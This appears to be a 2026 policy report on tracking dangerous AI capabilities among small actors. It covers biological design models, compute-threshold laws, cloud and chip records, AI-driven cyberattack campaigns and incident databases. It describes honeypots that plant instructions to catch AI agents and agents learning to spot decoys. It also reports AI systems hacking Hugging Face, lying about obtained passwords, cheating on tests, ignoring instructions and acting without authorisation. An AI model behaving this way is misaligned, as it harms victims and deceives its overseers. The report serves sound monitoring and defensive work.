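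Maiwald and colleagues caution that nobody has worked out how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm. A filtered tool regaining its lost scores is therefore no longer much of a warning, and should be expected from now on. It would be a warning if the retrained tool outperformed the best public tools at a hazardous task. Righetti and colleagues published their result partly because Evo 2 is far from doing that, and they think the risk from the retrained version is low.

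The more worrying result of the weekend experiment is that the coding agent found the data, adapted the software and ran the training. Lukosiute knew how to work with AI models and had training code that Black and colleagues had lacked, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable. Even so, the shortage of people with both biological and programming skills now offers less protection, and it will offer even less as open-weight coding agents improve.

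### Filtering the text that general models read

Developers can also filter language models' training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text on biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did little better than guessing on tests of hazardous knowledge and kept their general ability. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models given safeguards after training. According to The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, filtering increased training computation by less than 1 per cent.

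Retraining a model can still be cheap even if its cost rises tenfold. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full retraining run of the kind O'Brien's team used would cost about $50, if the attacker already had a suitable collection of hazardous text. Building that collection may be the larger obstacle. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. Every defence O'Brien's team tried failed when an attacker combined retraining with supplied documents.

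Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can give lasting protection when developers remove a whole scientific field, but generally not when they remove only a narrow topic. They also point out that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. A developer's claim to have filtered hazardous text is therefore worth little without test results from a retrained copy of the model that had access to a search tool.

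### Protein design moves into general models

Until recently, researchers used specialised models to design proteins that bind to a chosen target. In August, eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reported that two of Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models had produced 1,320 designs for 15 targets. Outside companies confirmed in laboratory tests that some of the designs worked. The same models also carried out complex chemical analysis in minutes. A general model may use specialised ones for part of this work, so a tester should record which tools the model had.

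Even a low success rate can be useful, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 10 per cent chance of binding, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). In practice the successes probably cluster on the easier targets, so a hard target would need a larger batch.

Finding a molecule that binds to a target is an early step in making many medicines, and a protein that binds isn't necessarily harmful or even useful. The change matters because a list of biological tools would no longer include every model that can design such proteins. The next warning sign would be an open-weight general model that designs working binders without specialised help. Testers can check for this safely by using harmless targets.

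### What outsiders can watch

Turning a digital design into a living thing usually requires DNA, which most laboratories order from companies that make it. Many of these companies screen orders by comparing each sequence with known hazardous ones and checking who the customer is. Righetti and colleagues want governments to make screening mandatory, because a coding agent can't get around a physical step as easily as it can retrain a model.

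AI can weaken this check by proposing sequences that work like a known hazard but look different. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that redesigned proteins could get past the screening software then in use. They worked with its makers on a fix, after which the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. A flagged order from a customer with no clear reason to place it is a strong reason to investigate, and it comes before any harm is done. But it doesn't show whether AI was involved, few people outside the companies see it, and it doesn't cover chemical weapons.

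Epoch AI's survey *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, 72 of which it classes as notable. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test such models for safety before release, but Righetti and colleagues, citing Epoch AI, report that fewer than 2.5 per cent of releases had any such test. If that applies to the whole database, fewer than 30 models were tested. Most of the rest are probably harmless, so a missing test isn't a warning in itself. Surveys are more useful for finding the few untested tools that work with hazardous material and perform unusually well.

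New training data may be the best public warning sign for design tools. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the protein structures behind AlphaFold 2, accumulated over decades of laboratory work, cost about $12 billion, some 240,000 times what they estimate training the model would cost today. Code and computing power cost far less than the data. The ESM-2 experiments also suggest that new data matters, since those models became good at a family of viruses only after training on data from that family.

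Anyone watching for warning signs should notice when somebody publishes new measurements of how changes to a dangerous pathogen affect its behaviour, and ask what a model could learn from them that it couldn't learn from existing data. Some researchers propose tiers of access, so that only approved users could obtain the most hazardous new datasets. This would slow some vaccine research, which needs the same data, and it couldn't withdraw data that are already public.

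Commercial secrecy is restricting some training data. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that the OpenFold consortium released all its training data but that companies increasingly keep theirs private. Isomorphic Labs, for example, credits unpublished data and methods for large gains in its drug-design system. Private data are harder for small actors to get, but outsiders also can't see what models trained on them have learned.

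## What compute-based rules miss

Biological design tools are much too small for laws that cover only the largest training runs, and so are most other models that small actors can build. These laws count the operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers perform while training a model. A common estimate is

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

where the weights are the ones the model uses for each token. A model with 10 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ operations.

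If a data-centre graphics card performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, 10²³ operations cost about $210,000, 10²⁵ cost about $21 million and 10²⁶ cost about $210 million.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The count includes the first large training run, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, secure its weights and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

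The Commission's guidelines set a separate test for people who modify someone else's model. Modifiers take on a developer's duties for their changes only if those changes take more than about a third of the computation that the original took. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, they could use up to about 10²⁵ more without taking on any of those duties.

California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on each new model above that threshold and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in New York and Illinois that also cover transparency,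 safety frameworks and incident reports.

California may extend its AI rules to more companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover as one of the choices the state faces in putting SB 53 into practice. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations, which are not yet requirements, including baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

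Rules for cloud companies have made less progress. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train powerful models. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposed reporting requirement a year later. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, June 2026) still treated customer checks as a proposal and noted the objection that such checks conflict with privacy rules.

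A company can be well above a compute threshold and still owe no report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. California's SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked for a stronger state law after the hack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concluded that EU law required a report of the hack but might not require reports of future incidents. The compute threshold is unlikely to explain these gaps, since OpenAI trains some of the largest models in the world. The threshold determines which developers have duties, but the events they must report depend on other definitions in the law.

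### A filter rather than a measurement

Regulators use computation because it is easy to check and known in advance. A developer has to plan a large run months ahead, so it can estimate the number of operations before the model exists, whereas capability tests need a model to test. Very few companies can pay for 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold also exempts almost everyone else from the paperwork.

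The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A weather model could cross the legal threshold without being able to help anyone carry out an attack, while a small model tuned for hazardous chemistry could stay far below it. A watcher who learns that a model is below the threshold can safely conclude only that the law probably didn't require anyone to test it.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

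A threshold stays where lawmakers put it while developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years

operations needed = operations needed today / rᵗ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that r is about 6. Other estimates are lower, so half that rate is also worth considering.

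| Time from now | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Falls below 10²⁵ | After about 15 months | After about 25 months |

A capability that needs exactly 10²⁶ operations today falls below California's threshold with the first efficiency improvement, and the last row shows when it also falls below the EU's. After two years at the sixfold rate, the training run would cost about $6 million instead of $210 million, even if hardware got no cheaper.

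Small actors may not benefit that fast, because they can't use methods that labs keep secret and some methods help mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) concluded from experiments at different scales that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. The sixfold rate is therefore best treated as the upper end of what a small actor could achieve alone.

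AI is also getting cheaper to use. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This cost also depends on cheaper chips and on what sellers charge, so the estimate helps predict how many people can afford a capability but is a poor guide to how much training the capability needs. Using 13 in the formula by mistake would put the fall below 10²⁵ at 11 months instead of 15.

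### Anthropic's figures for Claude

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published the best evidence so far that California's compute threshold is already too high to cover many leading models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the remark that many models used "considerably less" and reports a later clarification that the count includes post-training.

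Most of the 2026 Claude models are far more capable than GPT-4, yet used less than five times its estimated training computation. California's requirements for each new frontier model would not apply to any model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, although Anthropic tests its leading models anyway. A less careful developer using the same methods could legally release a similar model in California without publishing a report on it.

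The statement covers most Claude models, but not all. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, guesses that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. He also gives a reason not to dismiss compute limits yet. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. Both inputs are guesses, but the reasoning is sound, because the usefulness of a limit depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need, and the most dangerous ones have so far appeared in the biggest models.

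backslashN's own worry is about international agreements to slow AI down. Many of these depend on inspectors watching every large cluster of chips. If a frontier model needs less computation than the planners assumed, clusters too small to attract inspectors will be able to train one sooner.

### Post-training and the one-third rule

Developers now get much of a model's skill from post-training, which takes relatively little computation for what it adds. Z.AI, for example, built GLM-5.3 on an unchanged base model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites a finding that, on some science and mathematics tests, an ordinary model would have needed ten times as much training computation to match a model of similar size that reasons at length before answering.

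The EU's one-third rule is meant for people who modify models, but it would rarely apply to them. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which had been trained on about 18 trillion tokens using roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule's threshold would be a third of that, or 1.2 × 10²⁴. Their fine-tuning took seven GPU-hours and about 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/100,000 of that threshold, and nearly doubled the model's score on competition mathematics.

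Even an attacker with $1 million would stay under the threshold of one-third of the original training compute. OpenAI assumed that an attacker on gpt-oss-120b would have at least that much money, which buys about 5 × 10²³ operations at $3 per card-hour. Ruiloba Portilla uses an estimate of 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for the model's original training, so the attacker would use about a tenth as much compute. An attacker would have to spend around $3.4 million to reach one-third.

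The rule spares thousands of companies a developer's duties when they only lightly adapt a model. But people watching for warning signs can't rely on it to reveal a dangerous derivative.

### Thinking for longer

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from the base model. They divide these into three kinds. Inference gains come from using more computation when the model runs. Systems gains come from what people add to the base model, such as tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning for a narrow use. Asset gains come from something the developer didn't have, such as secret data.

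Gains at inference time let small models substitute for larger ones. Goemans and colleagues cite a method in which a model writes many answers and repeatedly combines the best parts. This let an open-weight Qwen model with 4 billion weights match OpenAI's much larger o3-mini on some tests. They also note that DeepSeek V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

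Researchers have tried to estimate how much more computation a model needs when answering questions to make up for less training. Ruiloba Portilla compared models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. To score 70 per cent, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,000 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla puts the increase at 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but the published token counts support the lower figure. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of 10 to 100 times.

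Token counts overstate the extra computation, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. If the model with less training is a third of the other's size, 14 times as many tokens take only about five times the computation.

Attackers can easily afford 14 times as many tokens, which would cost less than $17 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's price for AISI's simulated network attack. That is far less than the price of one run with Claude. But nobody has shown that the ratio for science questions also holds for hacking, and extra tokens don't help a model that is stuck.

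In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off after a certain number of thinking tokens, and models with more training do better at every token budget. The philosopher Toby Ord had raised the possibility that longer thinking could make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 10²⁷. If matching each tenfold increase in training compute takes 14 times the tokens, closing this gap would take about 2,700 times as many (14³), and scores would probably level off long before then.

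The benefit of longer thinking also varies by task. OpenAI released two versions of gpt-oss together, having used about nine times as much computation to train the larger one. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. Longer thinking seems to help weak models least on the hardest work, which is somewhat reassuring, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

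The analysis measures only single runs. It leaves out the method that would suit an attacker best, which is to make repeated attempts and use a check to pick out the successes. Where an attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked, the true exchange rate could be more favourable than 14 to 1.

### Scaffolds and private data

Training-compute thresholds don't account for scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep, an agent Google built by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger. They describe it as the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Other teams with far less money have since built similar systems.

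One objection is that the best-known demonstrations used frontier or near-frontier models, so the base model still matters most. Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model sets the upper limit on capability, but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level as freely available models improve. The reply matters more than the objection when monitoring small actors, because they rarely need the best system.

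Asset gains are the hardest to estimate, because outsiders can't test a model with data they don't have. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved results by the same amount as 1,000 times more training would have. They are mainly thinking of governments, which hold classified data on weapons and software flaws, but a biology company with its own laboratory results might gain in the same way.

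### Capability from very small runs

Distilled models can stay far below any compute threshold. Four billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Training a student model with 32 billion weights once on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations (6 × 32 billion × 4 billion), and generating the tokens adds less than half that amount. Training R1, the teacher, took more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3,000 times as many as both steps combined. The EU counts the operations used to generate the tokens, but nobody adds the teacher's training to the student's total.

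New York's legislators saw this gap, and the bill they passed in June 2025 covered some models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. They and the governor then agreed on changes that brought the law closer to California's. Even the original bill would not have covered the models distilled from R1, since 10²¹ operations cost only about $2,000 in GPU time.

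Ord's other concern was that developers might combine distillation with longer thinking. A model would think at length about hard problems, and its best answers would be used to train a better model of the same size, which could then repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence of such a loop but thinks the conditions for one are in place. In that analysis, the cost of running a large set of tests at a given score fell by a median of 73-fold a year. This figure is very unstable, and using a different average and excluding one outlying group reduces it to 27-fold. Even the lower rate is enough to make large collections of carefully reasoned answers affordable to small groups.

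The operation count also doesn't reflect the size of the trained model, which determines who can run it. A developer with 10²⁴ operations could train a model with 17 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens or one with 8.3 billion weights on 20 trillion. The law treats the two alike, but at 4 bits per weight the second takes up only about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Developers increasingly choose to train smaller models on more data. Ruiloba Portilla found that models were shrinking by about half every 15 months, relative to the size that an older rule gave as the best use of a given amount of computation.

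Biological models fall below the thresholds for a different reason: they learn from less data. Evo 2, one of the largest, has up to 40 billion weights and learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. It probably isn't a general-purpose model under the Act either. The US order that President Trump revoked had set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it, but its developers released the model a month after the order ended. No sensible threshold could cover the retraining of ESM-2, which cost less than $80.

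### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results after every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. In the original experiments, this cut communication about 500-fold, enough to make ordinary internet connections usable.

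In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. Training on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. The run showed that the method works outside a laboratory, but not that anyone could train a frontier model this way.

Spreading a training run across many sites makes it harder to find, although the law still applies to the run's total compute. A developer would need about 2,900 cards to complete 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That many cards in one building would draw attention, but thirty sites with about 100 cards each would look like thirty ordinary customers unless somebody compared their records.

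### Why keep compute thresholds?

Despite these gaps, the largest training runs tend to produce new capabilities first. A rule that covers only those runs makes a few companies test early and publish some of what they find, which can help people who monitor small actors even if the rule never applies to those actors.

Lawmakers can also lower a threshold. MIRI, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement with much stricter limits:

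| Proposed limit | What would happen above it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations in training | Prohibited |
| 10²³ operations in post-training | Prohibited |
| 10²² operations in training | Declaration, approval and oversight |

A single data-centre card would reach the lowest of these limits in about nine and a half months. The post-training limit would stop OpenAI's hypothetical attacker with a million-dollar budget, but the fine-tuning in *s1* used one ten-thousandth of the compute it allows.

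Ruiloba Portilla wrote the inference analysis during a fellowship at MIRI to find out whether longer thinking would make these limits useless, and concluded that it only weakens them. Training still seems to set a ceiling on what extra tokens can achieve. Ruiloba Portilla recommends setting limits low enough to allow for those gains and checking regularly whether the exchange rate has changed. The analysis has little data, and most of its training figures for closed models are estimates, so regulators shouldn't treat the ceiling as fixed.

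Lowering a threshold gets harder each time. To keep pace with sixfold yearly progress, California would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁶ operations to about 8 × 10²² within four years. A training run of that size costs about $160,000 at today's prices, which many universities can afford. Regulators would then need another way to decide which projects deserve attention, such as a short capability test. The EU's power to add smaller models because of their abilities partly meets this need, but somebody has to notice the model first.

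OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first large run. Loss measures what a run achieved, so a developer couldn't get under the limit just by using better algorithms. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would miss whatever the model gains from it. The plan also depends on labs sharing their figures, and small actors would have no reason to take part.

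### Records that would still help

Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many and for how long. Goemans and colleagues describe three checks these companies could make: confirming customers' identities, automatically scanning some activity for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual amounts of computation. Each check is weak alone, and a customer who rents bare hardware may hide what it is running. They suggest combining the checks, so that a provider looks at detailed logs only when the scan flags possible misuse during a surge in computation that no verified purpose explains. They say nobody has studied in depth whether this would be legal or affordable.

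These checks would work best for medium-sized projects. A provider can notice a new customer who rents 300 GPUs for two months and ask what the project is, but a fine-tune as short as the one in *s1* looks like thousands of other jobs.

Chip sales give an earlier but vaguer sign. An organisation with 500 data-centre cards can perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, somewhat more than the estimate for training gpt-oss-120b. A seller's records could show which small organisations have enough cards to train a serious model from scratch, perhaps a year before one appears. The records don't show what buyers do with the cards, and they omit anyone who rents or buys second-hand.

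Records of inference would cover activity that training thresholds miss. Searching a large body of code for flaws can take many copies of a model running for weeks, which may show up in the records as heavy, steady use by one customer. Goemans and colleagues doubt that such use will stay unusual enough to notice as ordinary companies run more agents.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computation by purpose, including research, monitoring and answering customers, and record the user, the model and the number of card-hours for each job. The logs are meant to verify a slowdown among the leading companies, but Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that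 size in a large company's records could hide far more computation than a small actor would need, so the logs would be more useful for finding heavy customers than for proving that nobody had misused a model.

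## Reading attacks, decoys and incident reports

Cloud companies' records can show who has enough computing power to build something dangerous. Once people use a dangerous capability, they leave more direct evidence in victims' logs, on decoy servers, in breach reports and in public posts. This evidence comes late and rarely shows which model the attacker used.

Official alerts can come late, as they did for the attack framework ARTEX. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), ARTEX came out in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it by August. The FBI issued its first alert on 13 November, at least 74 days after the misuse began. By then, GitHub had removed the project, and Microsoft had described an attack that used it.

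### What AI companies and security firms see

The developer of a closed model can read what attackers ask it to do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic had records of the conversations, so it could learn things that no victim could have learned from its own logs. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

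Anthropic noticed the activity two months before it told the public. Its report also left out the network addresses and other technical traces that would have let outsiders check the account. The main limitation is that a developer sees only its own service. If reports of misuse fall, attackers may have given up or moved to open-weight models on their own machines.

Security firms see attacks from the victim's side. Microsoft said that a group it links to the Chinese state used ARTEX in October after compromising ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The group's agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike described a separate ARTEX campaign in which attackers targeted more than 200 organisations and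 planted malware at nine.

Breaking into nine out of 200 organisations is a success rate of at most 4.5 per cent. At that rate, a campaign ten times as large would break into about 90 organisations without the attackers becoming any more skilled. A watcher should therefore record how many targets a campaign had as well as how many it broke into.

In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui of CrowdStrike says the firm is following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent a target and asked it to find a way in, without saying how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Loui says many groups get by with older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

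These reports give good detail about single attacks but are a poor basis for estimating how many occur. Firms mostly see attacks on their own customers, choose which cases to publish and sell protection against the threat they describe. Government warnings can be even vaguer. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks, including CyberStrikeAI, but gave no count and didn't distinguish attempts from successful break-ins.

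### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, looks like a real target but has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who tries to break in is an attacker or a researcher. The owner can record everything the intruder does.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes how the non-profit Palisade Research used decoy servers to look for AI agents. Most attacks on such servers come from simple scripts that try the same passwords and commands everywhere. The researchers hid messages for language models in the text the server displays after login. They asked the reader to run a meaningless command in one message and to name the first American president in another. An agent may follow such requests, which a simple script can't interpret.

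A person could also follow the instructions in the message, so the researchers measured how long each reply took. Their own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary scripts were as fast as the agents, so an intruder counted as a confirmed agent only if it both understood the message and answered quickly.

In the roughly three months up to January 2025, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, came from possible agents. At least one of the eight was probably a person, since the intruder often took more than ten seconds between commands. With counts this small, even a doubling to 16 in the next three months could have been due to chance.

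The result is a useful baseline for early 2025 but weak evidence about late 2026. The decoys covered only ten addresses and one kind of remote login, so they would have missed agents that attack websites. The method also depends on agents obeying planted instructions, and developers have since trained models to resist them. If an old decoy now catches fewer agents, they may just have become harder to fool.

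Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a hacking agent recognised 97 per cent of common decoys when its instructions listed the usual clues, and 19 per cent when they did not.

Decoys can also show when attackers start using a newly announced flaw. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoys that a researcher had left vulnerable. Nobody had yet reported mass exploitation, so the decoys gave website owners evidence of real attacks while many still had time to install the fix. A break-in at a decoy doesn't by itself show that AI helped the attacker.

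### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 several governments reported more attacks. The most detailed public figures are in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. It counts reports of actual or possible leaks of personal data through unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
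|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October, to the 16th | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's and more than nine times April's. The numbers had been climbing since June, so anyone tracking them monthly would have had a mild warning before the jump. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month.

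*Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of the website Nippon.com, says that AI tools powered many of these attacks. The regulator's table can't confirm this because it doesn't record how attackers got in. It also leaves out finance and telecoms companies, which report elsewhere.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it published no count, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). It identified ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention and named five others.

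The most useful part of the NCSC's account, quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), distinguishes what had changed from what hadn't. Speed, persistence and cost had changed, which the NCSC attributed to the frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The weaknesses that attackers exploited were not new, and the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get.

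The surprise was therefore that an old capability had become cheap. The relevant measurement was how many ordinary, badly maintained systems an agent could search per dollar. If searching one network costs $500 of a person's working time but only $5 with an agent, the same budget covers 100 times as many networks, including small ones that no one would have bothered to attack before.

On 5 December, the FBI broadened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns back to at least October and describes targets in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean the attackers had an unusually advanced model. In the campaigns documented so far, people still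 chose the targets and directed the tools.

The British statements show how slowly a rise in attacks becomes visible. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still reported no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had increased in September, which means it told the public 55 to 84 days after the increase began. The earlier statements were about attacks in general, not just AI-assisted ones, which may partly explain the difference.

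### Incident databases

Several organisations keep lists of cases in which AI systems caused harm or behaved in unwanted ways. The lists are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but their totals depend heavily on how the compilers find and count cases.

The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. A single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026), covers a study of nearly 700 cases and has a summary written by AI. A count of the monitor's entries would therefore reflect news coverage better than the number of incidents.

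METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 18 cases from METR's own tests and 24 from a language model's search of public sources. METR had found more than 100 solutions in its tests that it judged to be cheating, but listed only those it considered most interesting. This selection makes the collection more readable, but it also means the number of cases can't show a trend.

Databases are also likely to miss incidents involving small actors. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), assesses incidents from summer 2026 in which agents took actions that nobody had specifically authorised. IST could assess them because OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute had reported them, and it still asked for more detail. A hobbyist whose agent does the same thing may have no duty to report it and no staff to investigate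 it.

### Searching public posts for misbehaving agents

People often post screenshots when an AI system does something strange. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched such posts for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users or developers didn't want. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) examined more than 183,420 transcripts of conversations and command-line sessions shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and identified 698 incidents related to scheming.

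Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) describes how the researchers filtered 3.39 million posts that mentioned an AI model and a suspicious behaviour and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model screened the posts, a more detailed step scored those that remained, and a final step removed duplicates. The incidents included AI systems that lied to users, ignored instructions and got around safeguards.

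The number of incidents per month grew 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming grew 1.7-fold, so growing public interest doesn't easily explain the whole increase. Adjusting for the growth in discussion leaves about a 2.9-fold increase (4.9 ÷ 1.7). But many more people were using agents by March, and agents have more chances than chatbots to delete a file or ignore an instruction. Without data on hours of use, we can't tell whether the average agent had become more likely to misbehave.

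Only 0.4 per cent of the transcripts counted as incidents, so even a low rate of screening errors could distort the total. If the screening accepted one harmless transcript in 1,000, about 180 of the 698 incidents would be false. Users can also edit a screenshot, leave out the instruction that caused the behaviour or post only the strangest of many conversations.

Bordoloi, a critic writing for the technology site Sify, argues that the study's wording is stronger than its data support. This is a fair objection to the word "scheming", because a transcript rarely shows whether a model pursued a hidden goal or made a mistake and then described it badly. The objection is weaker against the incidents themselves, because a user who loses files is harmed whatever the cause, and the study found behaviours outside the laboratory that researchers had previously reported only in experiments.

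Agents sometimes leave public traces. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that used it to communicate while working on a web search task. The agents said they were from OpenAI. All the posts may have come from one badly controlled task, so the unexpected behaviour is more informative to a watcher than the number of posts.

### Did the attacker use AI, and which model?

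Investigators usually see only what reached the victim's computers. The FBI lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords as signs of an agent. Speed alone is weak evidence, since Palisade's ordinary scripts were as fast as its agents. Adapting to an unfamiliar error is better evidence, because a simple script would repeat the same request or stop.

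Some attackers leave the word "artex" in the label that their software sends to each server. The label helps when it is present, but anyone can change it, and the FBI has seen attackers use reassuring words such as "authorized" instead. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the bureau also listed 102 network addresses. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used in October may belong to an innocent customer in December.

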